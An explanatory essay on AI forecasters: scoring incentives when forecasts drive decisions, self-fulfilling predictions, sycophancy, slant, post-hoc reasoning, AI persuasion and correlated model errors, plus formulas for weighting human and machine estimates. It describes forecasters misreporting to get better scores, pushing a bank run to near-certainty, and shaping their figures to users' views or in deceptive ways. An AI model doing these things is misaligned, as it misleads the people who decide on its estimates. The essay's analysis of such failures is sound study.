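An AI forecaster's track record comes mostly from questions where its answers don't affect the outcome. When people use its estimates to choose between policies, it can sometimes score better by misreporting, and even an honest estimate can change the event it describes. Several systems may also agree only because they share a mistake.

### Scores that depend on the decision

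Suppose a minister can adopt policy A, which has an 80% chance of success, or policy B, which has a 5% chance. He asks a forecaster to estimate both chances, adopts the policy with the higher estimate, and later scores her on the result. Nobody learns how the other policy would have turned out, so he can't score her forecast for it.

If she reports both figures honestly, he adopts A, and her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she reports 5% for B and 4% for A, he adopts B, and her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is much better. She gains by steering him towards a policy that will almost certainly fail, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable success. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts of any single event, but here her report also determines which event is scored.

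Prediction markets have the same weakness when someone uses them to make a decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she trades honestly, the manager hires B and she expects to earn nothing, because she agrees with the market about B. If she pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and she expects to earn money for correcting A's figure.

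Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove what restores honest reporting. Apart from rare exceptions when there is only one forecaster, every action must have some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts say. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's score by the chance that he would take the action he took. Suppose the minister draws lots, giving the policy with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. An honest forecaster's expected score is

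0.9 × (0.16 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.1) = 0.2075.

The chances cancel out, so she gains nothing by changing which policy he favours and does best by being honest about both. The 2014 paper compares the minister to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those he rarely marks.

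Drawing lots with a 10% chance of adopting B lowers the overall chance of success from 80% to 72.5%. Reducing B's chance to 1% brings it back to about 79%, but a score under B would then have to be multiplied by 100. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that if the minister pays for accuracy under any such scheme, his largest possible payment grows without limit as B's chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) therefore looks for a substitute for the lottery, drawing on methods that use other forecasters' reports in place of an outcome nobody observes. The substitute would work poorly if the forecasters tended to make the same mistakes.

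A foundation that awards hundreds of small grants could accept a lottery, but a government could hardly invade a country because an unlikely draw selected that option. The minister may also be unable to keep his promise to draw lots. Once he has seen that A is far better, he has a strong reason to skip the draw, and a forecaster who expects him to skip it has the same incentive she had without the lottery.

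He could instead ask only which policy to adopt and reward the forecaster if that policy succeeds. She would then expect the reward 80% of the time under A and 5% under B, so she would recommend A without any lottery. But he would not learn how much better A is, which he may need to know if A costs more.

Both methods assume that the forecaster doesn't care which policy the decision maker adopts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with forecasters who do care, using payments that compensate them for what they lose when the decision goes against them. Setting those payments would require a fair idea of what the forecaster stands to lose.

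### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a bank run. A newspaper publishes an AI forecast of whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

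p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Oesterheld and his co-authors count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about the chance of a run once the forecast is published. The forecasts that pass this test are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with a forecast of 100%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
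| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest and have the same expected score, but a run is nine times as likely after the second. Accuracy therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. A forecaster who cared only about her score would instead publish 100%, which overstates the danger and makes a run almost certain.

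This happens with other formulas too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the forecaster's belief exactly, unless it is 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a scoring rule that keeps the best forecast close to an honest one, but it penalizes errors at some probabilities vastly more than the same errors at others. For questions with three or more possible answers, no scoring rule can guarantee that the best forecast will be close to an honest one.

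Their alternative is to train the forecaster in rounds. It publishes a forecast, and developers observe how often runs follow and train it to match that frequency, without rewarding it for its influence. If the newspaper covered many similar banks and began by publishing 50%, runs would follow 47.6% of the time, the next forecast would be lower, and later ones would eventually settle at 10%. If it began at 65%, the forecasts would climb to 90%. The forecaster doesn't steer events in either case, but how often the banks suffer runs depends on which forecast the developers happened to start with. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which repeated training settles on the least accurate available predictor.

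A good track record doesn't rule out this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no practical test can distinguish its predictions from accurate ones. In the bank example, runs would follow a 90% forecast 90% of the time, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

### What present systems learn from

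Developers who train language models specifically to forecast usually reward them with a proper score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward. The systems in *AlphaBet* (2026) and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) learn from questions that have already been settled. A model can't change the result of last year's election by forecasting it, so this training doesn't reward it for making its own forecasts come true, such as by undermining support for a good policy or starting a bank run.

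The incentive could appear if developers trained a system on live questions after people had acted on its forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a system called FutureWorld that forecasts open questions and receives its reward once they resolve. If few people see the forecasts, they have little influence for training to exploit. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A forecaster that a dozen central banks consulted would have far more of this power than one that a blogger tried out.

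Current AI systems can still make self-fulfilling forecasts without any incentive to do so. If a newspaper published an AI forecast that a bank run would happen the next day, depositors would react to it no matter how the developers had trained the system.

A proper score also doesn't guarantee honest estimates in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained the same model with five different scoring rules, each of which in theory rewards honest estimates most. The version trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the version trained with the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. With limited training, a model's estimates therefore depend partly on its developers' choice of scoring rule, which users don't see.

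Scott Alexander is less worried about incentives. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he contrasts AI forecasters with traders on prediction markets, who can make money by exploiting a badly worded question. An AI system isn't after the user's money, he argues, so the user can ask it for the causal estimate she wants, even if nobody can grade the answer. He is probably right about present systems' motives, but she still can't tell whether the estimate is any good if nobody can grade it.

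### Agreement with the user and political slant

A chatbot can give a slanted estimate without having a goal of its own. Alexander complains that at worst, a chatbot will work out a user's opinion from her chat history and "parrot it back" to her. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training on human ratings can encourage it if raters prefer answers they agree with.

Forecasting contests reveal little about sycophancy, because every system receives the same neutrally worded question. A campaigner, by contrast, might tell a system how much she hopes for a treaty. She can test for sycophancy by asking how likely the treaty is in two new conversations, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, with the same facts in each. If the supporter gets 8% and the opponent gets 2%, the difference comes from the stated opinions. She should then discount both figures, since either may differ from what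 the system would have told a neutral user.

Forecasting contests are also poor at revealing political slant. If a well-calibrated system added five percentage points to every forecast for one party's candidates, its expected Brier score on those questions would worsen by only 0.05² = 0.0025. That is about a seventh of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in January 2026, when the gap was still considered real. Yet five points in every close race could matter a great deal to donors deciding where to spend.

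Researchers could look for slant directly by checking whether one party's candidates win less often than the system predicts. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point slant this way, they would need roughly 600 to 800 settled questions with independent outcomes. A faster method is to describe an election between invented candidates, swap the party labels, and compare the two forecasts. Some difference may be legitimate, because parties differ in how well they turn out their voters. But labels can also affect forecasts more than they should. Jensen and colleagues used otherwise identical nuclear scenarios to show how much a country's name can change a model's answers.

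Alexander warns that a technology company might be biased, a government might require bias, or bias might leak in from the training text despite everyone's efforts. He proposes letting AI forecasters bet against one another and trusting the market price. This would penalize a bias that only some of the systems had, but if they all shared it, there might be no one to bet against it.

### Deception and stated reasons

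A forecast is deceptive if the system gives a figure that differs from its own estimate to mislead. This is harder to establish than an ordinary lie, such as a false claim that a program passed a test, which anyone can check by running the test. No single outcome can show that a system gave 20% when its own estimate was 40%. A low rate of lying reported in the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, would therefore be only indirect evidence that the model's forecasts are honest.

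Probes, which read a model's internal activity, provide more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues cite research in which probabilities taken from probes were better calibrated than those the models stated. The models' internal activity therefore held information that their stated forecasts did not convey. A model may simply be bad at turning that information into a percentage, so the gap need not be deception. Evidence of deception would have to show that the stated figures differed from the internal ones in a direction that served some purpose.

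The same research found that many forecasts were largely settled before the model wrote any of its reasoning. In those cases, the written reasons can't fully explain the number. FutureSearch's system, for example, may have fixed its estimate near 7% before it listed four obstacles to halving respiratory infections. Xu and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't prove every written explanation is a justification for an answer already fixed.

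Training may make this worse. When developers reward a model according to how an event turned out, they may also reward reasoning that makes the known outcome sound inevitable, whatever the evidence suggested at the time. Models that reasoned at length were also worse calibrated on prediction-market questions, apparently because the extra reasoning raised their confidence without adding evidence.

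Researchers can audit an explanation by checking whether the evidence available at the time supports it. Xu and colleagues point out that a successful audit doesn't show that the explanation produced the forecast. Testing that requires telling the system that the stated reason no longer holds and seeing whether the forecast changes.

Stated reasons can be useful even when they didn't produce the estimate. People can still check them, and they helped Yuan and colleagues' second model correct inconsistent forecasts. But a panel that refutes one can't infer from that how far to lower the estimate, because that reason may have contributed nothing to it.

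### Persuasion and accuracy

A panel that can't tell where a number came from may judge it by how convincing the system sounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that this is a mistake. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

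In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points towards the position. Those who talked to an AI system moved 4.6 points further than that. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them, and they could earn up to £1,000 for doing well. Eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, did not significantly improve their results.

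The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. That difference is weak evidence because there were only 13 groups, but the individual conversations support the same conclusion, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

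In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. So the AI's advantage extended to real donations, though only small ones.

The experiments measured paid volunteers' opinions about policy rather than their judgments of probability, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade, which an AI forecaster usually isn't told to do. But a forecaster that cites 212 sources also supplies more claims than a committee can check, and these results suggest that the committee will find it convincing whether or not the claims are right. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a committee that votes the same afternoon will decide before they fade.

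### Agreement between models

People who distrust one system often ask another, which helps only if the second system makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

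Models from the same company had more errors in common, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. A user who consults the best system from each company may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to make the same errors.

The rate is higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

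These are examination questions, so the rates may not carry over to forecasts. Some wrong answers are also tempting to everyone, and independent human experts might choose the same ones. Still, forecasting systems have further reasons to make the same mistakes, because many run on the same few models and read the same news.

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and all five say yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the models err independently, each yes multiplies the odds by 4, so the final odds are 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Now suppose the models all give one shared answer on 80% of questions, because they rely on the same article or reason in the same way, and answer independently on the rest, with each model still 80% accurate in both cases. All five are then right together 70.6% of the time and wrong together 16.0%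 of the time. Their agreement makes yes 81.5% likely, barely more than the 80% from one model alone.

Preseen's estimate of a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China adds little to FutureSearch's 1% if the two systems rely on similar models and sources. Asking one model to check another's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

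A group of forecasters benefits more from variety than from size. Xu and colleagues report that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. In one study they cite, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. In another, models made more substantial revisions when each received its own share of the evidence than when all received the same material.

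## How much weight to give when combining human and machine estimates

When a person combines her estimate with an AI forecaster's, how much each should count depends on how large their mistakes are and how often they make the same ones. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts. Their formula shows when a person should mix the machine's estimate with her own and when she should drop her own entirely.

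### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose an official has to forecast how many people will apply for a new benefit. Her forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation), s_h, of 10,000, and an AI forecaster's have a typical error, s_m, of 8,000. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

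If the machine's estimate gets a weight of w and the official's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m.

The last term comes from errors that the two share, which averaging can't cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight on the machine that makes the total smallest:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_m) ÷ (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m).

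If r is 0.3, the weight on the machine (working in thousands) is (100 − 24) ÷ (100 + 64 − 48), or about 0.66. If the official expects 60,000 applications and the machine's estimate is 50,000, the combined forecast is about 53,400. Its typical error is 7,100, smaller than either forecaster's alone. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the machine | Weight on the official | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
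|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 6,200 | 6,400 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 7,100 | 7,300 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 7,800 | 8,100 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 7,800 | 8,800 |

The official's weight reaches zero when r equals s_m ÷ s_h, which here is 0.8. This happens when her estimate amounts to the machine's estimate plus unrelated mistakes of her own, so that it adds no information. If those mistakes have a typical size of 6,000, her total error is √(8,000² + 6,000²) = 10,000 and the correlation is 0.8.

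At a correlation of 0.9, the official's weight is negative. The two forecasters nearly always miss in the same direction, and she misses by more, so the truth is probably further from her estimate than the machine's estimate is. The formula would combine her 60,000 and the machine's 50,000 into 46,000. Hardly anyone knows r well enough to act on this, so it is safer to give her estimate zero weight than a negative one.

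Philosophers dispute whether to defer to a better source or weigh its estimate against one's own, and the answer is therefore partly empirical. As far as accuracy goes, the person should defer fully once r, the correlation between the two sets of errors, reaches s_m ÷ s_h, and should weigh the estimates below that. If the machine's errors are half the size of the person's, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to justify full deference. If the two are equally accurate, the person should defer fully only if their errors are identical.

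### Combining probabilities

Forecasters often combine probabilities by averaging their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take the panel member who gives a government a 30% chance of falling, while an AI forecaster gives 10%. Their log-odds are −0.847 and −2.197. With a weight of 0.65 on the machine, the average is

0.35 × (−0.847) + 0.65 × (−2.197) = −1.725,

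which converts back to about 15%. An ordinary weighted average of the two percentages would be 17%.

The two methods differ more when one forecast is extreme. With equal weights, 10% and 0.1% average to about 5% in the ordinary way and about 1% in log-odds. Ordinary averaging would give almost the same result if the lower forecast were 1% instead of 0.1%, a tenfold difference in probability. Log-odds averaging reflects that difference, but it also lets an overconfident forecaster move the result a long way. With equal weights, it is the same as the geometric mean of odds used by the Good Judgment Project, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) mentions among the rules that researchers have compared for combining several language models.

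A panel combining probabilities can find a weight by trying several on resolved questions and keeping the one that gives the best Brier score. Bates and Granger's formula doesn't give this weight directly, because the outcome of each question is either yes or no.

### When nobody knows the right weight

In practice, people have to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews five decades of research and reports that a simple average, which uses none of these estimates, is very hard to beat. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy should do better.

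Part of the answer is that an estimated weight contains errors too. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the resulting increase in average squared error as the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. In the official's case, with r at 0.3, a weight that is typically off by 0.2 raises the average squared error from 50.2 to 54.8 (in thousands squared), compared with 53 for equal weights. She would need about 20 past cases with known outcomes before she could expect her estimated weight to beat equal weights, and for a new kind of policy she may have none.

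Equal weights are a poor choice, though, when one source is much better or the errors are highly correlated. In the example, the plain average is less accurate than the machine alone once the correlation passes about 0.58.

Bias is a separate problem because it carries over into the combined forecast. If the machine's forecasts run 6,000 too high on average, a combined forecast that gives the machine a weight of 0.66 takes on about 3,900 of that bias, and its typical error rises from 7,100 to 8,100. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger's procedure begins by checking each set of forecasts for bias and correcting it before setting any weights, which also requires a record of past forecasts. If the official and the machine are biased in the same direction, no choice of weights will remove the bias.

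Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask how a person can safely use a machine's estimates when she doesn't know how accurate they are. They assume only that the estimates track the truth to some minimum degree. If the machine's errors are unrelated to hers or tend to run in the opposite direction, she can give its estimates a small weight and be sure of improving her own on average. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of improving only when her own errors are large enough, and the machine's guaranteed accuracy high enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

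They then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The AI's average squared error was nearly three times the people's, but because the correlation was so low, Bates and Granger's formula would still give the AI about a fifth of the weight.

On ForecastBench questions, Byun and Wilder report a correlation of 0.96, which would give the people's estimates no weight. That figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The people's average squared error in the comparison was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, so something may be wrong with the data.

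Telling the model to reason as a contrarian gave the most useful result. On the social science experiments, this made the AI less accurate, raising its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but its errors now tended to be negatively correlated with the people's. The people's forecasts, corrected for their habitual errors, had a squared error of 0.00524 alone, 0.00510 when combined with the ordinary AI forecasts, and 0.00490 when combined with the contrarian ones. The gains are small, but they show that less accurate AI forecasts can improve a combined estimate more than accurate ones do. The effect was also unreliable, because no other prompt tested produced a negative correlation.

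### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure how much people use advice by asking for an estimate, showing them the advice and asking again. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If the panel member starts at 30%, sees the AI's 10% and settles on 20%, her weight on advice is 0.5. This is the w of the earlier formula, but she has chosen it by feel. The right weight for two equally good and unbiased estimates is 0.5, and people usually give advice less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 participants, finds that people gave advisers whose description suggested low quality nearly as much weight as neutral ones, moving 32% of the way towards the former and 37% towards the latter, compared with 48% towards good advisers.

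Someone who gives the machine's estimate too little weight can still get most of the benefit of using it. If the official gave it a weight of 0.37 when the best weight was 0.66, her typical error would be 7,700, compared with 7,100 at the best weight and 10,000 if she ignored the machine.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, although it was more accurate on average. People who had not seen it perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Their paper is the usual source for the common belief that people distrust advice from machines in particular, known as algorithm aversion, but its finding is narrower than that.

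*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, the opposite of aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound below the truth. Those who thought the advice came from other people moved 30% of the way towards it, and those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45%. The difference also appeared when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction, but it shrank when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

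The two findings are compatible, because Logg and her co-authors didn't show people the algorithm's mistakes. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found is the bigger danger for AI forecasters, whose mistakes are public. A minister might drop a well-calibrated system the first time a confident forecast turns out wrong, although one miss is almost no evidence about its accuracy.

Studies with language models show that people can like an adviser without following its advice. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 189 people rated an algorithmic financial adviser as more trustworthy than a human expert and said they were more likely to rely on it. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied people deciding how much to donate to charity, and their final decisions were much the same whether they had talked to an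 AI, talked to a person or received no advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also distinguishes studies that ask bystanders to judge advice from studies of people who must decide whether to follow it.

In the donation study, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when the researchers put the decision to it directly. When it advised people in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. A system's record on isolated questions may therefore be a poor basis for weighting the advice it gives after a long exchange with a user.

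In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made 32 forecasts each. When they saw advice from two AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. Whether a third is too much depends on the same quantities as before, including how often the two sources make the same mistakes.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research on language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

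The average combines cases where people were better than the AI, in which the combination beat people alone by 0.46, with cases where the AI was better, in which the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks shows this pattern. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

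These losses mostly reflect how people combined their own estimates with the AI's, since in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. They don't show that human estimates are useless whenever the AI is better. With the right weights, a combination of two estimates is on average at least as accurate as the better one, because the other can be given zero weight.

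*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI assistants improve people's forecasts. The study asked 991 people six questions about future events. Some could consult a language model instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect historical rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both kinds of assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. One question had a large effect on the results, and without it the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Six questions are too few to settle how large the benefit is. The study also compared only people with different assistants, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better by copying the AI's number.

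*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule for yes-or-no judgments. A person and a machine decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The rule is then right 82.6% of the time, better than the machine and better than a majority of three people (78.4%). If the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule reaches only 86.8%, worse than the machine alone, because the second person too often sides with the first when the machine is correct.

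Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, including 422 ForecastBench questions that 500 people had answered. It beat the three-person majority on all six, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone beat the rule on every dataset. People's errors overlapped with the machine's, which left little room for improvement. In the venture study, Csaszar and colleagues also found no benefit from averaging a person's estimates with a model's in any pairing they examined.

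Combining human and machine estimates has worked better when the human estimate comes from a strong crowd. Alur and colleagues report that averaging their system's forecasts with the market consensus beat the consensus alone, so the forecasts contained information that the consensus lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models. The individual models were more accurate, but the people differed more from one another, and mixed groups had some of both advantages.

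That variety disappears if everyone consults the same system first. Imagine 100 officials whose errors are independent and typically 10,000. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of only 1,000. If each official moves halfway towards the same AI estimate, which has a typical error of 8,000, each official's error falls to 6,400, but the error of their average rises to about 4,000. Real officials share many errors, so the error of their average would be above 1,000 to begin with and the damage would be smaller. Schoenegger and his co-authors looked for this effect and found no consistent evidence of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) still identifies it as a new risk, because when many people privately consult a single authoritative source, their errors can become alike without any of them noticing. The group can avoid the problem by collecting the human forecasts first and adding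 the AI's estimate once, at the end.

### What a person can add

A person's estimate deserves weight when its errors differ from the machine's, and the most reliable way to make different errors is to know something the machine doesn't. Berger and colleagues describe Choudhary and co-authors' distinction between digital data, which an AI can read, and experience that only people have. Combining the two should help most when a question depends on both. For example, a shop's demand planner may know that a competitor is about to close, while the sales data cover only the past. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that planners' knowledge of promotions and special events can complement a statistical forecast, but that planners can also overreact and add bias when they adjust it.

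Some of these human advantages are temporary. In Telling the Future, de Neufville says that AI agents can't open some web pages that people can read, though he expects developers to fix this. The agents also sometimes miss connections that another forecaster would make. He used to think that people had a larger advantage in their intuition, gained from experience, about how things usually go. He now thinks people often rely on that intuition because they lack the time for analysis that an AI can do.

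A person can also contribute by using a different method on the same facts. If an AI forecasts whether a government will fall by starting from how often similar governments have fallen, a person might go through the members of parliament and count likely votes. Her estimate may be less accurate than the machine's and still deserve weight, as the contrarian forecasts did. It deserves less if she sees the machine's figure before she starts counting, because she will then tend to resolve doubtful votes in a way that agrees with it.

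When a person has separate evidence, even the best weighted average can be the wrong way to combine the estimates. Suppose 5% of governments in this position fall by June. The AI forecaster has raised its estimate to 10% because of bad polls, and the panel member has raised hers to 30% because two ministers have told her privately that they will resign. The polls have roughly doubled the odds, and the resignations have multiplied them by about eight. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the starting odds should be multiplied by both factors, which gives a combined chance of just over 47%, higher than either forecast. An average with any positive weights would stay between 10% and 30%. But if the ministers decided to resign because of the polls, multiplying by both factors would count much of the same evidence twice, and the right answer would be closer to her 30%.

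## When overseers should defer, and who answers for the decision

However the panel combines its estimates, the overseer is the person or body that decides what to do about a government that may fall and answers for that decision afterwards. Overseers rarely know the error sizes and correlations needed to weight the machine's estimate exactly, so they need rougher conditions that they can check in advance.

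### Six conditions for relying on an estimate

Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers each supply part of this list of conditions, and no single author proposes all of it. One condition comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, but only after it has made good decisions where less is at stake.

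| Condition | Who proposes it | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A scored record on the same kind of question | Lange; Narayanan and Kapoor | Give the estimate much less weight |
| No stake in the answer | Bengio and colleagues | Discount advice that suits the adviser, but not advice against its interest |
| Errors independent of the overseer's other sources | Follows from Bates and Granger's formula | Count sources that agree as one source |
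| Reasons that people can check | Narayanan and Kapoor, for governments | Rely on the record alone, and give little weight if there is none |
| Low or reversible stakes | Bentham's Bulldog | Keep the probability, but check more before acting |
| A person able to notice failure | Lange | Treat human approval as no check at all |

An estimate can lose most of its weight when the machine has no record on that kind of question. The official who forecasts benefit applications gave the machine a weight of 0.66 when its errors were somewhat smaller than hers. If a new kind of benefit doubled the machine's error and left hers unchanged, the best weight would fall to 0.20. She can't know that the error has doubled until she has scored some forecasts for the new benefit, so until then she has to guess how different the new benefit is from the old ones.

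High stakes don't make an estimate less accurate. If 10% is the best available estimate of the chance of war, it is still the best estimate when thousands of lives depend on it. But the overseer should check it more thoroughly and prefer actions she can undo if it proves wrong.

A person who can notice failure improves decisions even if the machine's accuracy stays the same. If one estimate in ten contains a serious error, a reviewer who catches half of these errors leaves them in 5% of estimates. A reviewer who catches one in twenty leaves them in 9.5%, although the file shows a human signature either way.

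### Next quarter's inflation

Most of the conditions for deferring are met when a central bank asks an AI system to forecast next quarter's inflation. Statisticians will soon publish the actual figure, so the bank can score every forecast. AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions about data series, which include economic statistics. Economists can check the system's reasons against fuel prices and wage settlements, and the bank can usually reverse a small change in interest rates at a later meeting.

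Even so, it takes a long time to build a track record by forecasting one country's inflation. Suppose the bank's own forecasts have a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, the AI's have 0.4, and the correlation between the errors is 0.8. The bank would need about 70 quarters, or nearly 18 years, to have a good chance of showing that the AI is more accurate. Scoring forecasts for many countries would shorten the wait, though by less than the number of countries suggests, because one oil shock affects them all. Testing the AI on past inflation is a poor substitute, because its training data may include the figures it is supposed to forecast.

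The bank can average the two forecasts while it waits and lose little accuracy. The plain average would have a typical error of 0.43 points, only slightly larger than the AI's and smaller than the bank's. A shopkeeper who only wants to plan her prices, and has no inflation forecast of her own, can use the AI's figure.

The bank also has to explain its interest rates to the public. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes how trust in experts, which institutions extend, lets a society understand more than any of its members does. He argues that agentic AI, which acts on its own, disrupts this. If the bank's economists can't explain the forecast behind a rate rise, the public is relying only on the forecaster's score and no longer on anyone's understanding.

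### A law's effect on crime over ten years

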